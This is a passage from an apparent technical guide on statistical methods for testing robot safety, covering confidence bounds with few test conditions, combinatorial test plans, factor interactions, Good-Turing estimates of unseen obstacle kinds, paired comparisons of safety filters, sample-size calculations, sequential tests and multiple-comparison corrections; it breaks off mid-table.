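The standard methods for grouped data need a fair number of groups. Abuelsamen recommends a bootstrap over objects, which draws objects at random from the tested ones, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the average success rate. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the average varies. The method works acceptably with 20 objects and a mixture of successes and failures. But the unfiltered humanoid had only two unfamiliar arrangements, with collision rates of 20 and 40 percent. A bootstrap can draw the ladders twice, the tubes twice, or one of each, so it can only produce 20, 30 or 40 percent. Nearly all the apparent precision of the resulting 20 to 40 percent interval is false.

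An interval that allows for the small number of conditions is the average of the per-condition rates plus or minus *ts*/√*k*, where *s* is the standard deviation of those rates and *t* comes from Student's distribution with *k* − 1 degrees of freedom. For 20 conditions *t* is 2.09, close to the familiar 1.96. For two conditions it is 12.7, and the humanoid's unfiltered collision rate becomes 30 percent plus or minus 127 points, so two arrangements can't support any estimate for a wider population. They also can't support an estimate of *r*. Chance would often produce a difference as large as that between 2 and 4 collisions in ten, so the best estimate of *r* is zero, but the data would also fit a large value.

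Mixed models have the same problem when there are only a handful of conditions. They often estimate the variance between conditions as exactly zero, and then treat every trial as independent. Bayesian versions avoid the zero by using a prior on how much conditions vary, but with two or three conditions the estimate depends mostly on that prior.

The crudest method is the most dependable when there are few conditions or few failures. The evaluator scores each condition as a pass if all its trials were clean and as a fail otherwise, then computes the Clopper-Pearson bound with the number of conditions as the sample size. One failed condition in 20 gives an upper bound of 21.6 percent on the share of conditions in which the robot would fail at least once in *m* trials. The average failure rate can't be higher than that share, so the bound covers it too, for any value of *r*. The method requires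 only that the evaluator drew the conditions at random and that one condition's result didn't affect another's.

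## What can be said about conditions that were never tested

If an evaluator draws 20 corridors at random from a hospital and the linen cart gets through all of them, the zero-failure bound also applies to the untested corridors, because the draw could have included any of them. This argument doesn't apply to many evaluations, because their conditions come from a list or a grid of factors. Their reports often give a coverage figure instead, but "95 percent coverage" can mean three different things.

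| What the percentage counts | Example for the linen cart | What a record without failures supports |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on a declared list | The cart has faced 38 of the 40 obstacles on the list | The cart got past those 38, and nothing follows about any other obstacle |
| Combinations of factors | The tests include 152 of the 160 possible pairings of factor levels | None of those 152 pairings makes the cart fail every time |
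| Encounters in real use | Tested kinds of obstacle make up 95 percent of what the cart will meet | The cart will meet an untested kind in 5 percent of encounters, with an unknown result |

A test can score well on one of these and badly on another. The humanoid made every crossing on its list, so its list coverage was 100 percent, but ladders and hanging tubes are probably a tiny part of what it would encounter in an office building. Only the last meaning accounts for how often conditions occur, so only it helps to bound a failure rate. If the cart fails in 1 percent of encounters with tested kinds, and untested kinds make up 5 percent of encounters, its overall failure rate is between about 1 and 6 percent, depending on how often it fails with the untested kinds.

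### Testing every pair of factors

Suppose the evaluator describes conditions by five factors: the obstacle's width, height and material, the lighting, and the floor. With four levels of each, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Running all of them is sometimes practical. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) tests a real robot arm over a full grid of three factors, including table height and camera viewpoint, at roughly a minute per trial. At that pace, 1,024 trials would take 17 hours. If each trial also needed ten minutes to set up the obstacle, they would take 188 hours.

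Combinatorial testing requires only that the trials cover every combination of levels for any two factors. There are ten ways to pick two factors out of five, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of levels, which makes 160 pairings. Each trial covers ten of them, so the plan needs at least 16 trials, and here 16 are enough. To build the plan, the evaluator draws a square with the four widths as rows and the four heights as columns, and treats each cell as a trial. The evaluator then places each material, each kind of lighting and each floor once in every row and column, arranging them so that every pairing among these three factors also occurs. The same counting gives 64 trials for covering every combination of levels for any three factors.

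| Plan | Trials | Pairs covered | Triples covered | Time at 11 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 16 | 100% | 25% | 3 hours |
| Every triple | 64 | 100% | 100% | 12 hours |
| Every combination | 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 188 hours |

Testing every pair of factor values is enough to find a failure caused by one or two factors. If the cart always hits chrome objects in bright light, one of the 16 trials will reveal the problem, whereas 16 random draws from the grid would include that pairing only 64 percent of the time.

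Some failures occur only when three factors combine. Suppose the cart's laser scanner misses thin objects, and its camera misses dark objects in dim light. The cart then hits an obstacle only if it is thin, dark and badly lit, because otherwise one of the two sensors detects it. The 16-trial plan has a 25 percent chance of including that combination. When a robot has backup sensors, its failures tend to require several conditions at once, so a robot with more backup sensors needs tests that combine more factors.

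The plan also relies on a bad combination causing a failure every time. The unfiltered humanoid hit the hanging tubes on only 4 of 10 crossings. At that rate, one trial would miss the problem 60 percent of the time, and the evaluator would need six trials of each combination, or 96 in all, for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. The plan also doesn't give a failure rate for the target population, because it gives every level equal weight, however common that level is there. And if clear glass isn't one of the four materials, the evaluator never tests the cart with it.

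Researchers in automated driving use such plans to find critical scenarios. For example, Wotawa (2022), a software-testing researcher at TU Graz in Austria, combines combinatorial testing with an ontology, a structured description of the things a car can encounter.

### Evidence that factors interact

Factors interact when their joint effect differs from what their separate effects predict. *THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) tested five robot-arm controllers on 20 simulated tasks while varying 14 factors, such as object colour, lighting, camera position and friction. Success rates fell by 30 to 50 percent when factors changed one at a time, and by at least 75 percent when they all changed together.

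The larger drop doesn't show that the factors interact, because fourteen unrelated factors that each cut success by 10 percent would together cut it by 77 percent. Part of the drop also came from harder tasks. The success rate of one controller, PerAct, fell by 28.1 percentage points to 6.4 percent with everything changed, and training it on scenes with all the changes recovered only 21.1 points. Pumacay and colleagues conclude that the changes made the tasks harder as well as unfamiliar.

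Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested for interactions more directly. They ran OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model, in 2,000 simulated trials for each of six changes and each of the 15 possible pairs. It succeeded in 85.75 percent of trials with a new background and in 57.3 percent with a new camera position. If the two changes acted independently, it would succeed in about 49 percent of trials with both, but it succeeded in 37.7 percent. All 15 pairs came out below the product of their separate rates, by about five points on average. The gap was statistically significant for 12 pairs, and the other three all involved lighting. (The significance tests treat all trials as independent, so the borderline results deserve some doubt.)

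Newer controllers cope much better with some single changes. *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports 88.4 percent success with changed cameras on the same benchmark, compared with 56.4 percent for OpenVLA-OFT. It reports a gain of only 0.3 points over its baseline when the arm starts in a new pose. These tests changed one condition at a time, so they don't measure how the newer controller handles combinations.

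All of these comparisons use averages, which can hide individual outcomes. In *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, Sawada and Kasahara (2026) fixed 400 simulated configurations and ran each with six changes applied separately, then together. At the mildest severity, a controller called VLA-JEPA failed in 13 percent of the combined runs, and in three-quarters of those failures the same configuration had passed all six separate tests. For OpenVLA-OFT at medium severity, 13.5 percent of configurations passed every separate test but failed the combined one, while 13.75 percent failed at least one separate test but passed the combined one, so the average barely moved even though the outcome changed in 27 percent of configurations.

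Chance can produce reversals like these. A controller that failed at random on 5 percent of runs, whatever the condition, would fail at least one of six separate tests 26 percent of the time and then usually pass the combined one. Sawada and Kasahara repeated the experiment for the three controllers with built-in randomness and found similar reversal rates, but random failures would also recur at similar rates. The OpenVLA-OFT result is more convincing because that controller has no built-in randomness. VLA-JEPA does have it, but fails on only 2.4 percent of runs under normal conditions, too few to account for new failures in 9.75 percent of configurations.

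The results cast doubt on a common way to save trials. *RoboView-Bias* (2025) measures visual factors one at a time, then tests interactions only among those that caused a significant drop. This saves a lot of work, but it assumes that factors that are harmless alone are also harmless in combination. Sawada and Kasahara's results suggest that this is sometimes false, because some configurations passed six separate tests and then failed when the changes were combined. Their design can't identify which two or three changes caused a failure, and they say that doing so would take targeted combinatorial tests. All of these studies measure whether a robot arm completes its task, so it is still uncertain how strongly factors interact in causing collisions.

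### Six radii in one layout

Varying a single factor over a range is still useful. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, Hao (2026) had a simulated arm reach past two pillars that its controller couldn't sense. The controller learned to avoid them only through penalties in training, where the pillars had a radius of 3 cm. Hao compared two rewards, one that penalised touching a pillar and one that also penalised coming within 8 cm of it. For each reward, Hao trained 30 controllers from different random seeds and tested each on 50 goals at six pillar radii. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached the goal without touching a pillar.

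| Pillar radius (cm) | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for contact only | 92.5 | 69.3 | 32.9 | 22.8 | 17.2 | 9.5 |
| Penalty for closeness too | 94.3 | 94.3 | 94.3 | 94.3 | 93.5 | 89.4 |

The two rewards give statistically indistinguishable results at the training radius, so no test with pillars of that size would have revealed the difference. A half-centimetre change in radius was enough to reveal it. On average, the controllers trained with the contact penalty passed within 1 cm of the pillars, and the others kept almost 5 cm away.

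The sweep also supports a conclusion about radii that Hao never tried. The controller can't sense the pillars, so it follows the same path whatever their radius. If that path clears a 5.5 cm pillar, it will also clear any thinner pillar in the same place, including one of 5.2 cm. This follows from geometry, so it needs no further trials. The same reasoning wouldn't hold for the humanoid, which has to detect obstacles. It could fail at both ends of the range, because a wider tube leaves less room to pass and a thinner one returns fewer laser points.

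The sweep's results don't apply to pillars in other positions. Each reward had 9,000 runs, but all of them used one layout, in which the pillars drifted by at most 1.5 cm. If someone moved a pillar 20 cm into the arm's path, the controller could not detect it. Even within the experiment, radius and position interact. With 5 cm pillars in their usual positions, the gap between them is about 2.4 cm, and with 3 cm pillars the largest drift still leaves 3.5 cm. But large pillars that drift towards each other can close the gap.

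### How often a new kind will turn up

A list or grid can't reveal how often the robot will meet something that isn't on it, but a record of real encounters can. Suppose someone follows the linen cart and notes the kind of obstacle in each of 50 randomly chosen encounters. Twelve kinds appear exactly once, five appear twice, and the rest appear more often. The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass, the probability that the next obstacle is of a kind not yet seen, is the number of kinds seen once divided by the number of observations:

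12/50 = 24 percent.

The reasoning is simple. Take one of the 50 records out and check whether its kind appears among the other 49. If it doesn't, that encounter would have been a surprise to anyone who had seen only the others. This happens for exactly 12 of the 50 records, so about 24 percent of encounters are surprises at this stage of the survey. (The method takes its name from I. J. Good and Alan Turing, who developed it for wartime codebreaking.)

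With 50 records, the estimate is rough. If *n*₁ kinds appear once and *n*₂ appear twice among *N* records, its standard error is about

√(*n*₁ + 2*n*₂ − *n*₁²/*N*) / *N*.

Here the standard error is 8.7 percentage points, so an approximate 95 percent interval runs from 7 to 41 percent. When no kind appears exactly once, the estimate is zero, which is no more trustworthy than a failure rate of zero after a few trials.

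The estimate assumes that the records are independent draws from the target population. If the observer walks one ward for an hour and passes the same trolley six times, the trolley no longer counts as a kind seen once, and the estimate of the missing mass is too low. A survey from August also can't be used to estimate how often the cart will meet a Christmas tree.

The missing mass depends even more on what counts as a kind. If the observer records the exact model of each object, perhaps 30 of the 50 will appear only once, which gives a missing mass of 60 percent. If the only kinds are "thin", "wide" and "moving", it will probably be zero. Broad kinds take far less data to collect than narrow ones, but they group together obstacles that the robot may handle very differently. In the tests by Wilcox and colleagues, π0.5 did much better with new examples of familiar kinds than with new kinds.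 An evaluator who treated every object as a new kind would count both in the missing mass.

The missing mass is the chance that the next encounter is of a new kind, not the chance that the cart fails. Suppose the cart also got through all 50 encounters without touching anything. The zero-failure bound on its failure rate is then 5.8 percent, far below the 24 percent chance of meeting a new kind. Both figures can hold because the cart got past every kind the first time it appeared, when it was still new to the survey. If the missing mass really is 24 percent, the bound implies that the cart fails in at most about a quarter of its encounters with new kinds. The missing mass matters most when the cart was tested on a list of kinds and the survey only recorded what was in the corridors.

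### Collecting every kind of driving scenario

An evaluator might prefer to keep surveying until every kind has turned up. Mathematicians call this the coupon collector's problem. With 20 equally likely kinds, the first record is always new, but once the survey has 19 of them, each further record has only a 1 in 20 chance of being the last. Adding up the average waits,

20/20 + 20/19 + … + 20/1 = 72 records.

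If there are 20 equally common kinds of encounter, a survey needs 117 records for a 95 percent chance of seeing all of them. It needs more if some kinds are rarer than others. A kind that makes up 1 percent of encounters takes 100 records on average to appear once. Unless the evaluator knows how many kinds exist, they can't tell from the records whether they have seen them all.

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, address that last difficulty for types of traffic scenario, such as a lane change or emergency braking. They add an imaginary undiscovered type to the list, assign it a frequency, and simulate how many recorded scenarios it would take to see every type, including the imaginary one. If the real recordings exceed that number and no new type has appeared, data collection can stop. They tried the method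 on four sets of frequencies, three of them invented and one, with six types of city scenario, based on published frequencies from US driving data.

For an undiscovered type that makes up 1 in 1,000 scenarios, three of the four sets required about 3,000 recordings at the 95 percent level, whether they had 6, 15 or 45 known types. For one that makes up 1 in 10,000, they required about 30,000. These numbers match the rule of three, applied to encountering an undiscovered type instead of to failing, so an evaluator can skip the simulation when the undiscovered type is assumed to be much rarer than every known one. The fourth set already contained types as rare as 1 in 10,000, and needed 46,000 recordings even for an undiscovered type that makes up 1 in 1,000.

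Hauer and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes independent recordings and offers no way to choose the imaginary type's frequency. They also note that more driving in flat country is unlikely to reveal what happens in the mountains. A complete list of types is not enough for the stopping rule they want, because each type must also be tested sufficiently, and a recording that is hard for one driving system may be easy for another. For example, a car that keeps a larger safety distance may never attempt the lane change that gave its predecessor trouble.

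Their rule would accept a database with no rain in it if it never rained while the cars were recording. A proposed framework for approving automated vehicles would catch this gap, because it requires the test scenarios to cover the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which the vehicle is supposed to work. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) starts from that requirement and proposes metrics to check whether scenarios collected from driving data cover all the relevant aspects of the domain. These metrics measure coverage of a declared list, so they can show that a season is missing but can't estimate how often a car will meet something that the list omits.

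A good coverage figure also doesn't guarantee a good test. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) compared test methods for automated driving and found that many fall short on effectiveness, validity or both.

### Many rare kinds

The rule from Hauer and colleagues limits how common any one undiscovered type can be, but not how common all undiscovered types are together. If there are 10,000 rare kinds of obstacle and the robot meets each of them once in 100,000 encounters, together they make up 10 percent of encounters. Statisticians call a distribution like this heavy-tailed.

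After 50,000 encounters, about 61 percent of those kinds would still be missing, and together they would account for 6 percent of everything the robot meets, even though each one is rarer than 1 in 10,000. The Good-Turing estimate, which divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of encounters, matches this share well. About 3,000 kinds would have appeared once, and 3,000 divided by 50,000 is 6 percent.

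More testing reduces the missing mass very slowly. Reducing it from 10 percent to 1 percent would take about 230,000 encounters. A linen cart that makes 200 trips a day and meets one obstacle on each would need more than three years. Repairs are slow too. If engineers found and fixed failures with 1,000 of the rare kinds, the other 9,000 would still account for 9 percent of encounters. These frequencies are invented, but the real ones may be similar if new kinds keep appearing at a steady rate during a survey.

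### Grouping kinds by what makes the robot fail

Some of the 10,000 rare kinds may cause the same failure. For example, a drip stand, a mop handle and a hanging cable may all be dangerous because they return too few laser points. If the rare kinds fell into 20 such groups of equal size, the robot would meet each group once in 200 encounters. It would meet all 20 after about 720 encounters on average, or less than four days of the cart's trips. Meeting all 10,000 kinds would take about 980,000 encounters, or 13 years. Driving researchers use a similar reduction. Hungar (2021), in *Scenario Space Exploration with Guaranteed Criticality Coverage*, generates concrete test cases by setting the parameters of a finite number of abstract scenarios.

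This reply to the heavy-tail argument assumes that the robot treats the members of a group alike, so that if it passes with the mop handle, it would also pass with the cable. The evaluator can test that assumption by drawing members of the group at random. But if the robot passes with ten of them, it could still fail with up to 26 percent of the group under the zero-failure bound, and lowering that figure below 5 percent takes 59 passes without a failure. Grouping therefore saves trials only if the evaluator has some other reason to believe that the members are alike.

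Obvious groupings of test conditions have turned out to be wrong for learned controllers. Fei and colleagues classed both added clutter and moved target objects as layout changes. Several controllers coped well with clutter but did much worse when the target had moved, which suggests that they had memorised its usual position. OpenVLA-OFT also seemed fairly robust to reworded instructions. But on one set of tasks it did about as well with no instruction, and when Fei and colleagues told it to fetch a different object, it almost always failed and tended to fetch the original one. It had passed the rewording tests largely by ignoring the instructions, so its robustness to rewording didn't extend to new instructions.

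Groups also change with the robot's hardware. New lighting cut the success rate of the original OpenVLA by 72 percentage points and that of OpenVLA-OFT by 11. Fei and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to a wrist camera, which the original OpenVLA doesn't use. An evaluator who reused one robot's groups for the other would badly misjudge the effect of lighting. A list of groups, like a list of kinds, can also be incomplete, because engineers usually learn of a new cause of failure by seeing it happen.

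The assumption is much safer when people understand how a component works. The humanoid's safety filter treats a ladder and a wardrobe alike if they fill the same squares of its grid. For stationary objects, the main uncertainty is whether the scanner detects them. An evaluator could place a few hundred objects in front of the scanner and count the laser points that come back from each, without walking the robot into any of them. There is no similar shortcut for testing the learned navigation controller.

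## Comparing two controllers, or one with and without a safety filter

To decide whether a safety filter helps, an evaluator needs the difference between the failure rates with and without it, and estimating each rate separately can leave that difference unclear. Among the hanging tubes, the humanoid that Compton and colleagues tested collided on 4 of 10 crossings without its filter and 0 of 10 with it. The Clopper-Pearson intervals, 12 to 74 percent and 0 to 31 percent, overlap, but this doesn't show that the two rates are equal. The intervals also don't account for both versions of the robot making the same ten crossings. A paired test does, and it requires its own calculation of how many trials to run.

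### Testing the humanoid's filter

The runs with and without the filter form matched pairs, and only pairs with different outcomes are evidence for preferring one version. The filtered robot never collided, so each collision without the filter gives one such pair. Two of these pairs involved ladders, four involved tubes and none involved the familiar obstacles.

If the filter made no difference, a collision that happened on only one run of a pair would be equally likely to be on the filtered or the unfiltered run. The probability that all four collisions among the tubes would happen on unfiltered runs would then be (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 16. A two-sided test also counts the equally unlikely case of all four happening on filtered runs, which gives a p-value of 0.125. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as lopsided as the observed one if there were no real difference. It is not the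 probability that the filter makes no difference, which also depends on how plausible that was before the test. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| Obstacles | Pairs that differ, all favouring the filter | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ladders | 2 of 10 | 0.5 |
| Hanging tubes | 4 of 10 | 0.125 |
| Both, pooled | 6 of 20 | 0.031 |

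Only the pooled result is significant, and pooling treats the six pairs as six independent tosses. They may not be independent, because the robot used the same ten routes in both environments and the six collisions may have come from only four of those routes. If the filter helps on some routes and hurts on others, two pairs from the same route should count as one toss. With four tosses, the p-value is 0.125 again.

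The obstacles raise the same problem. A filter could help in some arrangements and hurt in others, for instance by steering the robot sideways into something that the scanner misses. For a claim about new arrangements, each arrangement is therefore one toss, however many crossings the robot makes in it. Two tosses land the same way half the time, so two arrangements can never give a two-sided p-value below 0.5. Five arrangements that all favour the filter give 0.063 and six give 0.031, so an evaluator needs at least six, not counting any in which the two versions tie. (A one-sided test ignores the possibility that the filter does harm, which halves these values and lowers the minimum to five. That is hard to justify for a safety device.)

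The researchers could have supported the wider claim with fewer runs. Suppose the unfiltered robot collides on 30 percent of crossings, its combined rate past the ladders and tubes, and the filtered robot never does. With one matched pair of runs in each of 25 randomly drawn arrangements, at least six pairs have an 81 percent chance of differing. That takes 50 runs, ten fewer than they made, although building 25 arrangements is much more work than building three.

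### McNemar's test

The calculation above is the exact form of McNemar's test, the standard method for matched pairs with two possible outcomes. If only the first controller fails in *b* pairs and only the second fails in *c* pairs, the more familiar form of the test computes

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

and calls the difference significant if the result exceeds 3.84. This is an approximation for large numbers of differing pairs. For the hanging tubes it gives 4, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.046, so a researcher who used it would report a significant benefit where the exact test gives 0.125. Fisher's exact test, which ignores the matching, gives 0.087. An evaluator who tries all three and reports the lowest value has chosen the test by its result, so the plan should name the test in advance.

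Matching prevents either controller from getting easier conditions by chance. If one cart gets the crowded corridors and another the empty ones, the difference in their results partly reflects the corridors. With enough pairs, matching can reveal small differences. In simulation, Compton and colleagues started each controller from the same 1,024 positions. For goals on the same floor, their two-stage training method beat ordinary training by 3.0 percentage points with a two-minute limit, and the 95 percent confidence interval excluded zero. Its 0.6-point lead over a version without the second stage could have been due to chance.

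### How many trials a comparison needs

The number of test conditions needed depends on the size of the difference the evaluator wants to detect and on the test's power, which is the probability of detecting a difference of that size if it exists. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent power, which leaves a one-in-five chance of missing such a difference.

For matched pairs, Abuelsamen gives the formula

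*n* = [1.96 √*D* + 0.84 √(*D* − *δ*²)]² / *δ*²,

where *n* is the number of pairs, *δ* is the gap between the two success rates and *D* is the share of pairs that end differently. The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. To separate success rates of 50 and 70 percent, *δ* is 0.2, and the count depends heavily on how often the controllers disagree:

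| Share of pairs that differ | Matched pairs needed | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 37 | 74 |
| 30% | 57 | 114 |
| 40% | 77 | 154 |
| 50% | 96 | 192 |

The share of pairs with different outcomes can't be below 20 percent, because the success rates differ by 20 percentage points. It is exactly 20 percent when the better controller succeeds everywhere the worse one does. At 50 percent, the outcomes within a pair are unrelated and matching has no benefit. Without matching, the evaluator needs 93 trials per controller, or 186 runs in total. Abuelsamen assumes 30 percent and recommends 57 pairs, but acknowledges that the literature doesn't report this share. An evaluator can estimate it from a small pilot and should plan for a value somewhat higher than the pilot's estimate.

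Halving the gap roughly quadruples the count. According to *Physical AI*, separating success rates of 60 and 70 percent takes about 356 independent trials per controller, before any allowance for correlated trials. The same calculation works for failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂. With *p̄* as their average, the number of trials per controller is

*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

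| Failure rates to separate | Independent trials per controller |
|---|---|
| 50% and 30% | 93 |
| 40% and 30% | 356 |
| 10% and 5% | 435 |
| 10% and 1% | 100 |
| 1% and 0.1% | 1,059 |

Suppose the linen cart touches something on 10 percent of trips and its maker believes that a new filter reduces this to 1 percent. The evaluator needs about 100 trips with the filter and 100 without, and should expect around ten collisions without the filter and one with it. The formula is an approximation, and a standard correction for small counts raises the requirement to about 120 trips in each group.

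Matching saves few trials here because in most pairs neither trip has a collision. If the filter prevents collisions but never causes one, 9 percent of pairs differ, and the formula gives 85 pairs instead of 100 trials per cart. The exact test needs 87 pairs to have an 80 percent chance of at least six differing pairs. If the outcomes within a pair are unrelated, matching saves no trials.

Detecting the improvement also doesn't show that the improved cart is safe enough. With one collision in 100 filtered trips, the upper bound on the collision rate is 4.7 percent, so a hospital could be confident that the filter works without knowing whether the cart meets a 1 percent limit.

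### Stopping when the evidence is sufficient

Fixing the number of pairs in advance wastes tests if one controller turns out to be much better than the other. A sequential test lets the evaluator check the results after every pair and stop early. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test, N-SCORE, for scores that can take any value between 0 and 1.

It works like a gambler's account that starts with 1 unit. After each pair of trials, the evaluator multiplies the account by

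1 + *ξ*(*r*₁ − *r*₀),

where *r*₁ is the new controller's score, *r*₀ is the old one's, and *ξ* is the fraction of the account at stake, from 0 to 1. The stake may depend on earlier pairs but not on the pair about to be scored. If the new controller is no better on average, the game is at best fair, so the account isn't expected to grow. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the account ever reaches 20 units to 1 in 20. This covers every moment at which the evaluator might look, so stopping as soon as the account reaches 20 keeps the risk of a false claim at or below 5 percent.

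For the humanoid, a clean run would score 1 and a collision 0. An evaluator who staked the whole account on the filter every time would double it at each of the six differing pairs and finish with 64. A two-sided test splits the risk between two directions, which raises the target to 40. But a single pair in which only the filtered robot collided would have emptied the account permanently. With half the account at stake each time, the six pairs would bring it only to 11.4. N-SCORE starts with a stake of zero and adjusts it as results arrive. Like the sign test, it requires the pairs to be independent draws from the same population, so it doesn't solve the problem of having only two arrangements.

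Snyder and colleagues tried N-SCORE on results from a Toyota Research Institute (TRI) study of robot arms. The study compared a controller trained on many tasks before the task being tested with one trained on that task alone. The hardware data covered five tasks, with up to 50 trials per controller on each, or 500 in all. STEP, an earlier sequential test from the same line of work, counts only success or failure. It used 376 of those trials and reached a decision on two of the five tasks. N-SCORE, which gave partial credit on a scale of six to eight levels, used 286 trials and reached a decision on four. In simulation, the totals were 2,000 trials for the fixed plan, 1,280 for STEP and 598 for N-SCORE.

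These savings depend on the planned number of trials they are measured against. Snyder and colleagues call the 50 hardware trials per task arbitrary, and the saving would have been smaller if TRI had planned 30. The percentages also come from comparisons with fairly large gaps between controllers. When two controllers are nearly equal, a sequential test usually runs to its limit without a decision. For the 2025 work on comparing controllers that learn from demonstrations, which used between 10 and 50 trials, *Physical AI* reports up to 32 percent fewer trials at equal correctness and power.

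When a test stops early, the observed gap is on average larger than the true one, because the test is more likely to stop when chance has exaggerated the difference. This matters little if the only decision is which controller to keep, but a maker shouldn't advertise the observed gap as the filter's expected benefit.

### Whether graded scores help with collisions

Partial credit speeds up a comparison because it distinguishes an arm that nearly finished a task from one that never moved. On a simulated task of separating fruit, STEP needed 77 trials per controller, while N-SCORE, which uses partial credit, needed 18. Snyder and colleagues tested task success, progress and rewards, not collisions, so their results don't show whether a safety test would need similarly fewer trials.

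The humanoid shows why progress can be the wrong measure. It reached its goal on all 60 runs, so every run would have received full marks for progress, and the test would have shown no difference between the filtered and unfiltered versions. If the score had included speed, the unfiltered robot would probably have scored higher, since it was faster on average in every environment. Progress and completion also measure different things even when they agree, because a controller can make more progress on average without finishing more often.

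A graded measure of danger is more promising. For each run, the evaluator could record the smallest distance between the robot and any obstacle, cap it at 50 cm and rescale it from 0 to 1. Near misses then count as evidence, so the evaluator doesn't have to wait for collisions. In Hao's experiment with the two pillars, controllers that collided equally often at the training radius differed by about 4 cm in clearance, and this difference mattered when the pillars were later made thicker.

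The average clearance can still be misleading. A robot that keeps 45 cm from nearly everything but hits one obstacle in 50 has a better average than one that always keeps 30 cm and never hits anything. An evaluator could reduce this problem by counting all distances of 10 cm or more as fully safe, but fewer runs would then be informative. Abuelsamen also argues that a quantity a controller optimises can't also be used to judge it. The humanoid's filter works from the laser scanner, so the clearance should be measured with something else, such as an external motion-tracking system.

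A clearance score can help a developer choose quickly between two filters. To make a claim about collisions, the evaluator still has to count collisions or show that clearance predicts them for this robot and these kinds of obstacles.

### Keeping the comparison fair

No statistical test can correct for trials that favour one controller. To avoid this bias, *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit et al., 2024) sets out a procedure that Abuelsamen treats as the field's reference. The evaluator writes the success criteria before the first run, and somebody else scores the runs. The operator sets up each run to match a stored camera image, as RoboChallenge's testers do. The operator also alternates between controllers within one session, without knowing which is running. The evaluator reports raw counts instead of percentages.

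Alternating filtered and unfiltered trials matters because conditions drift. If a team runs all the unfiltered trials in the morning and all the filtered ones in the afternoon, the difference in results includes the effects of a draining battery, changing light and an operator who has learned where the robot gets stuck. Compton and colleagues matched the starts precisely but don't report the order of their runs or whether the operator knew which version was active. Blinding the operator is difficult because the robot visibly hesitates when the filter intervenes. A practical alternative is to have someone judge contacts from video cut to the moment of closest approach, using a definition of contact that the team fixed beforehand.

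The procedure doesn't specify a number of trials. In its worked example, the two controllers' success rates differ by 18 points. With 20 evaluations per controller, there is still more than a one-in-ten chance that the controller with the lower success rate is better. With 200 evaluations per controller, the same rates clearly show which is better.

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), a TRI study, fixed its counts at 50 trials per controller, task and condition on hardware and 200 in simulation. According to Abuelsamen, operators did not know which controller they were running, and the controllers ran in random order within each group of trials that shared a starting arrangement. The study covered nearly 2,000 real trials on nine robot stations and warned that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise.

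TRI did not derive its trial counts from a target difference. Ignoring any benefit from matching trials, 50 trials per controller give an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of about 27 percentage points when one controller succeeds half the time. With 200 trials per controller, the same chance applies to a gap of about 14 points. These counts are useful for comparing robot arms that often fail. In a safety test, reliably detecting the effect of a filter that eliminates a 10 percent collision rate takes about 75 trials per version, so 50 are too few.

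Many teams could run matched trials on this scale. Abuelsamen's 57 pairs on each of three tasks come to 342 runs, which would take about six hours at one minute per run, plus time for repairs, resets and scoring.

### Many comparisons at once

A 5 percent risk of a false claim applies to one test. Suppose a company tries five filters in three buildings and compares each with the unfiltered cart, which makes 15 tests. If none of the filters has any effect and the tests are independent, at least one result will be significant with a probability of 54 percent. Abuelsamen gives the example of 12 methods measured on seven aspects of performance. Of the 84 confidence intervals, about four would miss the true value by chance.

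The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests. With 15 tests, each p-value must be below 0.0033. This takes at least ten differing pairs, all favouring the filter, compared with six for a single test. In the power calculation, the stricter threshold raises the number of trials by about 80 percent. TRI used this correction for most of its comparisons, and Snyder and colleagues applied it to four RoboArena controllers, which form six pairs. N-SCORE separated all four controllers after 1,419 trials in total. A more general sequential method used 1,881 trials and couldn't separate two of the four.

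The correction has to cover every test that the evaluator would have reported if the result had been significant. Suppose a researcher tested the humanoid on ladders and tubes separately, found neither result significant, and then pooled them. That makes three tests, so each p-value would need to be below 0.017 (0.05/3), and the pooled p-value of 0.031 would no longer pass.

The same care applies to a claim that one change in conditions, such as dim lighting, makes a controller worse. Abuelsamen suggests 40 trials per change to find the most harmful ones. If a controller succeeds in half its trials under normal conditions and 30 percent in dim light, its success rate has fallen to 0.6 times its former value. With 40 trials in each condition, the 95 percent interval for that ratio runs from 0.34 to 1.06, which includes no change at all. Showing that dim light hurts takes 101 trials in each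 condition at 80 percent power. With about 50, the interval would exclude no change if the observed rates matched the true ones exactly, but random variation would spoil that roughly half the time. (The 101 is a little higher than the 93 in the earlier table because it refers to the ratio of the two rates, not their difference.)

### Published gains that may be chance

*What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) examines whether published improvements on simulated benchmarks are statistically significant. Most papers report only average scores, not how often two controllers ended the same episode differently. For each pair of averages, the study therefore works out whether the gap would be significant under all, some or none of the sets of episode outcomes that could have produced those averages.

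In a made-up example, two controllers each run the same 500 episodes, and the older one succeeds in 98 percent of them, failing ten. The table gives p-values from the exact matched-pair test for three possible scores by the newer controller.

| Newer controller's score | It fails only where the older one also fails | The two never fail in the same episode |
|---|---|---|
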